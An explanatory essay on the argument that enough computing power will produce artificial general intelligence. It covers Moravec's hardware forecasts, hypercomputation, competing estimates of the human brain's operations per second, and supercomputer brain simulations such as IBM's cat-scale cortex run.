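# Supercomputers, Hypercomputers and the Argument That Enough Computing Power Will Produce Artificial General Intelligence

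## What is the argument that enough computing power will produce AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since the 1970s, some researchers have argued that the main obstacle to building one is that computers are too slow. They estimate how much computing a human mind needs, then extend the past growth of computer hardware to predict the year it will reach that level. Logicians and philosophers also ask what a machine with unlimited computing power could do, and whether a mind needs something that no ordinary computer can provide, however fast it is.

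### Moravec's essay of 1976

Hans Moravec, a Stanford roboticist working on computer vision, gave an early and very blunt statement of the forecasting argument in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976). He begins with animal evolution. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs was something like a hydra, a double layer of cells with a primitive nerve net, yet both branches produced clever animals. Among the molluscs, he describes a filmed octopus that, faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreats to its lair several times and then comes out and pulls the cork. Among the vertebrates, he lists crows, which can take in numbers up to seven without counting (humans manage three or four), as well as dolphins, elephants and apes. Birds do some of their learning with brain areas that mammals do not have. If intelligence evolved repeatedly, in brains with different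 layouts, it probably does not depend on one lucky design.

Moravec developed this argument in a companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978). He argues that evolution and engineering are essentially the same process: try many possibilities, keep the best, and combine them. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, but both processes manage this by working in stages. Thirty two-way choices make about a billion combinations, but a designer who can settle them in three separate batches of ten has only about three thousand to try. Evolution similarly progressed from proteins to cells to organs to animals. Moravec concludes that when we find something in nature, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

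This is a decent argument against the idea that intelligence was a fluke, but a weaker guide to how long the work will take. Moravec concedes that none of the other animals has developed a technological culture, so what evolved repeatedly was something short of human intelligence. A task that is "not impossible" could take ten years or a thousand. Evolution took about a billion years to get from the first neurons to us.

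Moravec blamed hardware for how little two decades of AI research had produced. By his comparison with the nervous system, computers were about a million times too slow. Researchers were spending their careers looking for shortcuts that needed less computation, with no evidence that such shortcuts existed. He compared them to people trying to design the ideal aeroplane from first principles. Birds and insects had long shown that flight was possible, but a weak, heavy engine makes it very hard. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a roof shingle, and engineers can then learn aerodynamics by tinkering with bad aeroplanes that at least get off the ground.

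The argument is that faster machines would let researchers run rival schemes against each other and see which worked. Researchers could also leave more of the programming to software tools, and the gains would improve those tools and speed up the next round. The early systems would be ugly and wasteful, but Moravec thought this route would lead to efficient ones sooner than theory would.

The history of flight supports Moravec's slogan less than he suggests. Samuel Langley's full-size aeroplane of 1903 had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and it crashed into the Potomac twice. The Wrights flew nine days after the second crash, largely because they had worked out how to control an aircraft in the air. Power let people experiment, which is Moravec's real point, but someone still had to work out which problems the experiments needed to solve.

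He also predicted that a million dollars would buy roughly human-level computing power by 1986. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, so ten years later it would buy the equivalent of a million, which was his rough estimate for a human.

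### Three premises

Moravec's case, like most later versions of it, comes apart into three premises:

1. Requirement: a machine of size X is big enough to run a mind.
2. Supply: hardware reaches size X by date T.
3. Conversion: once the hardware exists, the software follows before long.

If all three hold, AGI arrives at T or soon after. The abstract of a later paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), has one sentence on each. Moravec writes that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware (conversion), estimates the processing power and memory needed to match the brain (requirement), and predicts that cheap machines will offer that much in the 2020s (supply).

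A failure of the conversion premise would damage the argument much more than an error in Moravec's X. If X is too low by a factor of a thousand, and computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, his forecast is fifteen years too early, but the argument survives. The requirement premise amounts to a claim that some program, running on a machine of size X, would be a mind, and it doesn't help us find that program. If the search could take centuries, T is almost useless for predicting when AGI will come. The octopus and the shingle are both there to support the conversion premise.

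The estimate of supply also depends on whose hardware counts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that when he first made his estimate, the computers available to AI researchers had stayed at about one million instructions per second for twenty years, and that they stayed there for another fifteen, even though chips were getting cheaper. In an exchange about the 1998 paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress follows the computer of the median researcher or the largest one available to anybody. If it follows the median, he observed, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. The choice between these two measures can change T by many years.

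People who discuss Moravec often confuse three versions of the argument, which make stronger or weaker claims about computing power ("compute" for short).

The mildest version of the argument is that AGI requires enough computing power. Hardly anyone disputes this, though people disagree about how much is needed. Moravec goes about this far in his 1976 introduction, where he describes processing power as an essential ingredient missing from other people's plans. In his exchange with Hanson, he adds a second ingredient, terabytes of accumulated knowledge. If computing power is necessary but not sufficient, the date when machines become powerful enough is only the earliest that AGI could arrive, and it might arrive much later or never.

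A bolder claim is that compute is the main bottleneck. On this view, other things are missing too, but researchers will find them fairly quickly once the hardware exists, so progress depends mainly on how fast computing power grows. That makes T a reasonable central guess. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, disagreed in a reply to Moravec, arguing that the field was short of basic ideas.

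Moravec's essay best fits the claim that compute is the bottleneck, which is also the weakest claim that will support a forecast. The strongest claim is that compute is sufficient, so that enough of it would produce AGI with little further thought. Moravec's phrase "Anything will fly" sounds like this stronger claim, as does his remark that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. But he also spends two long sections of the essay on how to connect and program a roomful of processors, and he expects progress to need "occasional insights into sub-problems".

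### Speeds and totals

Moravec measures computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very small piece of work. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, gives the examples of adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. His usual figure for the human brain is 100 million MIPS, and the conversion is simple:

100 million MIPS = 10^8 × 10^6 instructions per second = 10^14 instructions per second.

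Most recent writers instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on real-valued numbers, such as a multiplication. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but people usually treat them as equal in estimates that may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed, like kilometres per hour, while FLOP without the "/s" measures an amount of work, like kilometres. The two are easily confused. A machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A job of 10^25 FLOP would take it about 3,000 years, though 3,000 such machines could in principle share the job and finish in about one. Running a mind in real time requires a certain speed. Training one, or evolving one from scratch, requires a total amount of computation that can be out of reach even when the speed is not.

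A supercomputer is one of the fastest machines of its day, a standard that changes quickly. The term now covers the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI models. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the most powerful experimental supercomputers of that year linked thousands or tens of thousands of microprocessors, cost tens of millions of dollars, and reached a few million MIPS. That was still well under a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

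### What an ordinary computer can and cannot do

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing thought up an idealised computer now called the Turing machine. *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2000) describes it as a limitless memory and a scanner that moves back and forth through the memory one symbol at a time, reading and writing. Each action is as simple as "write 0". One version, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other Turing machine if its memory holds a description of that machine. Nearly every modern computer is a fast, finite version of the universal Turing machine.

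Without this result it would make little sense to measure minds and machines on a single scale of computing power. Given enough memory, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, but more slowly. So if a Turing machine could do the brain's work, the only hardware requirements would be enough speed and memory, as Moravec assumes.

Some tasks, however, are impossible for any Turing machine. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The logician Martin Davis formulated it in the early 1950s, though many textbooks credit Turing. Running the program does not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a billion years might stop the next day.

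No cleverer method works in every case either. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program stops on a given input. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, its behaviour makes either answer from H wrong, so H cannot exist. Logicians call a function uncomputable when no Turing machine can compute it for all inputs, however long it runs, so a faster processor does not help.

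The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions, without using insight. People often stretch it into a claim about every possible machine, or about the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) warns against this at length. Turing was analysing the work of human clerks, and neither the thesis nor the halting problem rules out a physical device that does more than a Turing machine. Claiming that the brain is an ordinary computer, or that it isn't, therefore requires a further argument.

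### Three meanings of "hypercomputer"

In the strict sense, a hypercomputer is a machine that can do what no Turing machine can. The Turing Project's *Hypercomputation Workshop* (2000), which announced a London meeting that year, gives much the same definition. Copeland and Proudfoot introduced the word "hypercomputation" in 1999, according to the Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science's *Hypercomputation*.

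The encyclopedia's example is an accelerating Turing machine. Its first step takes one minute, its second half a minute, its third a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes "0" on an answer square, then imitates the program and changes the "0" to "1" if the program ever stops. After two minutes the square holds the correct answer. The description contains no contradiction, but that does not mean anybody could build the machine. Writers at Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals), consider it exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains hypercomputers. They use the term only for thought experiments about programs that could never run.

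People also use "hypercomputer" loosely to mean an ordinary computer with as much speed and memory as you like. "Unlimited computer" is a better name. Such a machine could play perfect chess by searching through every legal game, because the rules can keep the number of games finite. It could not solve the halting problem, because however fast it is, it can complete only a finite number of steps, while the accelerating machine completes an infinite number.

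Google Cloud also sells a product called *AI Hypercomputer*, a package of AI chips, software and rental terms for customers who want to train or run AI models. Google (2025) promoted it as a way to get more intelligence per dollar, and Converge Digest's *Google Unveils 8th-Gen TPUs, AI Hypercomputer with Million-Scale Clusters* (2026) describes a version that can link more than a million accelerators, chips that specialise in AI arithmetic. Despite the name, these machines are supercomputers, since a Turing machine could do everything they do, given enough time.

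### Albanie's "Compute Theory of Everything"

Moravec's argument still has believers, including Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher who now works on evaluating AI systems. His year-end essay *Reflections on 2025*, published on December 30, 2025 (New Savanna, *The compute theory of everything*, 2026), has a section on what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything. Albanie (2025) traces the theory to Moravec's 1976 essay and treats Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) as a later statement of the same principle.

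Albanie came to accept this argument in early 2021, when a simple system beat the specialised vision systems he had spent months designing by hand at Oxford. It won mainly because its makers had used far more compute to train it. He reports that sceptical senior engineers had a similar experience in 2025, as AI tools began to do parts of their jobs. He thinks that increases in scale keep producing qualitative changes, and that the hardware due in the next few years will make the clusters of 2025 "look like pocket calculators". He concludes that if Moravec was right about hardware and performance, AI is not approaching a plateau.

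Albanie counts four separate lineages of intelligence (cephalopods, birds, cetaceans and primates), while Moravec names two main branches and several offshoots. Albanie's count slightly overstates Moravec's zoological evidence, because birds, cetaceans and primates all descend from vertebrates that already had brains, so they are not fully independent examples.

The more important change is that Albanie's conclusion does not depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He repeats Moravec's old figure for the brain only as history. His own evidence comes from personal experience and the recent record of AI, and nearly all of it is about conversion. The usual objection that nobody knows how much computing a brain does therefore does not apply to his argument. But he also cannot give a date for AGI, since performance could keep rising with hardware for a long time before reaching it.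 Predicting a date still requires an estimate of X, which is usually based on the brain.

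## How much computing power does a human brain represent?

Moravec's forecast depends on X, the computing speed a machine needs to run a mind. The human brain is the obvious basis for an estimate, but no instrument measures how much computing it does. Most researchers instead scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, or count the signals passing between brain cells and assume a small amount of computation for each. Their estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, though most of the figures below lie between 10^14 and 10^19.

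### Moravec's retina calculation

In his 1998 paper, Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most neural tissue, and roboticists had already written programs that did a similar job. About a million fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about how the light in one small patch of the image varies over space or time, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The eye gets through roughly ten images a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one detection. So for the retina:

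10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS.

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second.

The scaling factor is less reliable than it looks. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain is 30,000 times larger than that, and the ratio reaches 100,000 only if the retina is a third as big. A whole human retina covers about ten square centimetres, which would reduce the ratio to a few thousand.

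Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1976, using the visual system as a whole. He supposed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes images, was about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation on an image. A million points, a thousand operations on each, and ten images a second come to 10^10 operations per second. The PDP-10, a typical computer at the big AI laboratories, took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. It would have needed 160 seconds for a million points, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then divided this by about ten, because a general-purpose computer needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s for vision.

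Moravec reached his figure of a million for the whole nervous system another way, by measuring computing as unpredictability. The more bits it takes to specify what a device will do next, the more computing it does on this measure. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each free to fire or not fire every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits per second. The figure for the PDP-10 was at most 8.5 × 10^6. The ratio is nearly five million, which Moravec called "about a million". But neurons seem to fire far less often than he assumed, and rare firing is fairly predictable. A neuron that fires once a second on average produces about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, which reduces the ratio to around fifty thousand.

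A PDP-10 executed roughly one instruction per microsecond (1 MIPS), so Moravec's 1976 estimate of a million PDP-10s equals about 10^12 instructions per second. His 1998 estimate was about a hundred times higher.

By 1998 Moravec could also check his estimate for the brain against a chess match. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have, which is about a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he counted the near-even match as support for the estimate.

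It isn't much support, because nobody has an independent figure for how much of his brain's computing power Kasparov effectively used. If the brain ran at 10^16 instructions per second, one could just as easily suppose that he used a three-thousandth of that power. Better chess programs have since weakened the comparison further. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion connections between its neurons.

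Moravec also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against the brain's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If each stores one byte, the total is 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. The ratio in computers had been roughly the same for decades. But Moravec explains that this was because buyers spent their next dollar on memory or speed, whichever they were short of, so it is unclear why brains should have the same ratio.

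### Volume or neurons?

Anders Sandberg, a researcher who models brains on computers, raised the concern in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina may not be typical of the brain. It is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit much more computing into the same space.

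Sandberg also thought Moravec had scaled up incorrectly. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina has 10^8, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

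In his reply, Moravec defended volume as a far better guide to computing power than neuron count, but did not mention the direction of the error. He argued that two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize the computing done per unit of volume, however that volume is divided into cells. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as fifty small ones.

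Moravec probably has the stronger argument here. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, has about half the brain's neurons but a smaller share of its synapses, according to Byrnes, and it would be odd to credit it with half the brain's computing because of its neuron count. But scaling by volume doesn't make the retina a reliable yardstick. Moravec conceded that the retina, which has to be both thin and highly effective, may do more computing per unit of volume than ordinary brain tissue, which would make his estimate too high. He added that the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, may have evolved better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

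Sandberg made his own estimate without using the retina. Neurons in the cortex seem to form columns of about 100 cells, and he treated each column as a single unit of thought, which gave him about 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links, and if each link carries 100 signals per second, the total is 10^16 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, that is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

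This estimate is very sensitive to the number of columns, because the number of possible links grows with its square. Sandberg started from 30 billion cortical cells, which at 100 per column makes 3 × 10^8 columns. He rounded this to 10^8, which lowers the estimate by a factor of nine. Moravec objected to the whole approach, arguing that the number of switching events is a poor measure of useful computing because what matters is the final result, "not the fuss in doing it".

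### Scaling up from other parts of the brain

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied Moravec's general method to other parts of the brain. Scaling up a model of how the auditory system locates sounds gave him an estimate of 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) reports that Kurzweil settled on 10^16 as enough to reproduce the function of every brain region. That is higher than both estimates, but he still has to assume that the regions not yet modelled are about as easy to imitate as these.

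Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives an example of how badly the assumption can fail. Moravec counted the retina's detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels, and signals when something it predicted fails to appear. Neural networks trained to predict the firing of real retinal cells suggest that the retina alone needs about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, while Moravec estimated 10^14 for the entire brain.

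Carlsmith found that the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's estimate of 10^9 for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Doing the same with the estimates based on neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith puts little weight on the higher range, partly because the networks may use much more arithmetic than the task requires. But the networks reproduce the retina's behaviour on natural images better than various simpler models do, and Moravec's edge detectors omit much of that behaviour.

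Carlsmith applied the same method to the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture, so classifying ten a second takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match a human fully. In his middle case, the network needs 100 times more computing and the comparable work takes up between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high cases run from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The guesses are, as he says, "very made-up", but they would have to be fairly extreme to put the estimate far above 10^17 FLOP/s.

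### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method estimates the brain's computing power from the signals between neurons, without considering what any part of the brain is for. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a branching fibre. Each spike reaches thousands of synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The estimate is the number of synapses multiplied by the number of spikes per second and by the amount of arithmetic needed to represent the effect of each spike.

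The philosopher Nick Bostrom did this in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second, and 5 bits per signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he gave as 10^17 operations per second. Kurzweil's version has 10^14 connections, each able to reset in five thousandths of a second, for a total of about 10^16 events per second. To allow for complicated interactions in the branches where a neuron receives its signals, he multiplied by a thousand and got 10^19. He meant this as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's brain, whereas 10^16 would be enough for one that worked equally well.

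The firing rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong in these estimates. Bostrom assumes that neurons fire 100 times a second, and Kurzweil assumes 200. Carlsmith thinks an average between 0.1 and 1 is more plausible. At one spike per second, with everything else unchanged, Bostrom's figure falls from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^15.

Carlsmith's own count uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and his lower firing rates, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He expects, less confidently, that learning fits within that range as well. The brain also has chemical signals that spread widely, and non-neuronal cells that may do some of the processing. Carlsmith's best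 guess is that these add little to the total, since they are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

At least nine authors have published some version of this multiplication, according to his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Their results range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. The results shouldn't be treated as separate pieces of evidence, because they all depend on counting spikes arriving at synapses and would all be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

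### How much of a neuron matters?

Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, divided among 10^11 neurons, leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He was counting on very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole. Anyone who doubts that such programs are possible has to model the neurons themselves, and the computing power needed then depends on how detailed the model is.

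Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation, the project of copying a brain in software, estimates the computing power needed at different levels of detail. According to Carlsmith, the estimates start at 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. They rise to 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 if the model includes the cell's metabolism, and 10^43 if it simulates the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants expected the necessary level to lie between the spiking network and the metabolism, a gap of seven orders of magnitude, but they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

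Carlsmith suspects an error in the 10^18. The method used in the rest of the table seems to require 10^15 components, each updated 1,000 times per second at 10 FLOP per update, which makes 10^19 FLOP per second. Both figures are well above his own range, largely because the simulation updates every component that often whether or not a spike has arrived.

A single neuron may also be more complicated than a spike count suggests. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained deep neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. Carlsmith notes that using a network like theirs for every neuron could require about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or around 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which is ten million times what Moravec allowed.

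Simulating a neuron can take a lot of computing power even if the neuron itself does little computing. Byrnes compares multiplying numbers directly on a laptop's processor with using the laptop to simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as it multiplies them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times higher. In the 1990s, less exact copies had run the same games well enough for people to enjoy them on 25-megahertz PCs.

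Byrnes uses this argument to lower the estimate. He prefers an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 spike arrivals per second, with about 1 FLOP for each, then lowers the result by perhaps another factor of 100 to account for the difference between simulating neurons and running the algorithm they implement. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end 2023 gaming PC could run an AGI at human speed, by which he means one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

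He says he has no justification for the factor of 100. The games console shows that programmers can greatly reduce the computation needed when they know what the machine is supposed to do, but neuroscientists don't know this for most of the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor that people already understood completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the microprocessor processed information. Nobody yet knows which details of a neuron a program could leave out.

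### Communication and energy

Arithmetic may be the wrong thing to measure. Much of what a brain does is move signals around, and a computer whose processors wait for data can't use its full speed. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, therefore estimated the brain's capacity in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit used to rate how fast supercomputers search through a large random network of points and links. According to Carlsmith, the group counted each spike's passage through a synapse as crossing one link, which gives the brain between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 TEPS.

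Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. A brain with the same ratio would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but there is little reason to think the brain shares it. Engineers chose that ratio to suit the programs that supercomputers run, and a brain might devote far more of its resources to communication. Christiano compared the brain's communication capacity more loosely with that of a V100, a computer chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, and thought the chip was at least as good. Taken at face value, that would imply that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The TEPS figure is probably more useful for comparing communication directly than for estimating arithmetic.

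Physics also gives a rough ceiling on X. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an idealised computer using the same power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more, though this is not a strict limit because a brain need not work by operations that erase bits. In 1976 Moravec compared the brain with the same physical limit and estimated that it was about a hundred-millionth as efficient as physics allows. If he was even roughly right, the real requirement is far below the ceiling, and the 10^25 and 10^43 in the emulation table include a great deal of chemistry that contributes nothing to thought.

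### What the spread is worth in years

The faster hardware improves, the less an error in X moves the forecast. Moravec reported that computer performance doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in X moves the forecast by about five years at the slower rate and a little over three at the faster one. The table shows how far each estimate moves the date compared with Moravec's estimate of 10^14. Negative numbers mean an earlier date.

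| Estimate | Operations per second | Shift in years, 12-month doubling | Shift in years, 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: a million PDP-10s | 10^12 | −7 | −10 |
| Retina scaled by Sandberg's neuron ratio | 10^12 to 10^13 | −7 to −3 | −10 to −5 |
| Moravec, 1998: retina scaled by volume | 10^14 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlsmith: probably enough | 10^15 | 3 | 5 |
| Kurzweil: matching each region's function | 10^16 | 7 | 10 |
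| Sandberg: links between columns | 10^16 | 7 | 10 |
| AI Impacts: communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 7 to 12 | 10 to 17 |
| Bostrom: signals at synapses | 10^17 | 10 | 15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: spiking network | 10^18 | 13 | 20 |
| Kurzweil: simulating a particular brain | 10^19 | 17 | 25 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 10^21 | 23 | 35 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: metabolism | 10^25 | 37 | 55 |
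| Sandberg and Bostrom: single molecules | 10^43 | 96 | 145 |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers four orders of magnitude, or 13 to 20 years of growth in computing power at the 1990s rate. Moravec's prediction that cheap enough machines would arrive "in the 2020s" gives a ten-year window, which is more precise than the brain estimate behind it could justify. The spiking-network figure would move the date into the 2030s or 2040s. Slower growth would make all of these differences longer.

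Decades later, people still disagree about the figure. In 2023, 108 participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AI five years after someone first demonstrates one. Byrnes, writing that year, thought this was at least 3,000 times too high. Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he sees less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. His estimate deserves more weight than most of the others because he compared several methods, although he warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

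### What the number means

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, such as solving a complex software problem in an hour or reviewing a scientific paper in a week. He leaves out whether the machine would be conscious, and he doesn't estimate the minimum computing power needed. He compares the problem to wanting to build a brick bridge over a river when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks could do the job of the steel might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only a tenth as many.

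Some people think the minimum is far lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run a mind of human ability and speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it, because even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed would be too much for that chip, and its 16 megabytes of memory seem too little to hold what a person knows. Measuring the brain can't settle this dispute, because it is about how efficient a program could be.

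A program also needs memory, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that there is enough of it, with fast enough access, to keep the processors busy. Byrnes originally argued that an adult brain stores only about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on a gaming PC. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is still a thousandth of Moravec's figure, which assumes one byte per synapse.

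All these figures describe the computing power needed to run a mind once its program exists. Writing or training that program is a separate task and may take far more computing. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a good desktop computer Deep Blue's power for other tasks as well. By Moravec's numbers, such a machine would still have been thirty times too slow, but Clemmensen thought it showed that the hardware was ready and that the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

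## What has simulating brains on supercomputers shown?

If programming a mind is the hard part, one way to avoid it is to copy a mind that already works. Researchers have simulated large networks of neurons on supercomputers since the 2000s, and the largest have as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations are the most direct test so far of the idea that a brain-sized computer will produce a mind, and none has shown anything like intelligence.

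*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain in this sense, not even a worm's.

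### Networks the size of a brain

In 2009 a team from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*). The simulation used nearly all of Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory, roughly 15 bytes per synapse, and ran between a hundred and a thousand times slower than real time. Each simulated neuron was a point with no branches and followed a simple rule for when to fire.

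In Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, the team's partners claimed only that the simulation matched a cat's cortex in size. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* went further, reporting that the group had completely simulated a cat's brain. The headline's 4.5% assumes that the human brain has 20 billion neurons, which is roughly the number in the cortex alone. The whole brain has about 86 billion, so the true share was closer to 1%.

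Henry Markram, who led a rival project in Lausanne, wrote an open letter calling the cat claim a hoax. He said that point neurons leave out nearly everything a real neuron does, and that the network was less complex than an ant's brain. He was right that the comparison misled people, though his own project depended on the view that detail matters. IBM also could not have wired its network like a cat's cortex, because nobody had mapped one, and the network did not do anything that a cat does. An official at the laboratory that owned Dawn was pleased with the runs partly because they helped test the new machine's hardware and software.

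In 2013 researchers from Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate. They connected the neurons at random because they were testing how large a network their software, NEST, could handle.

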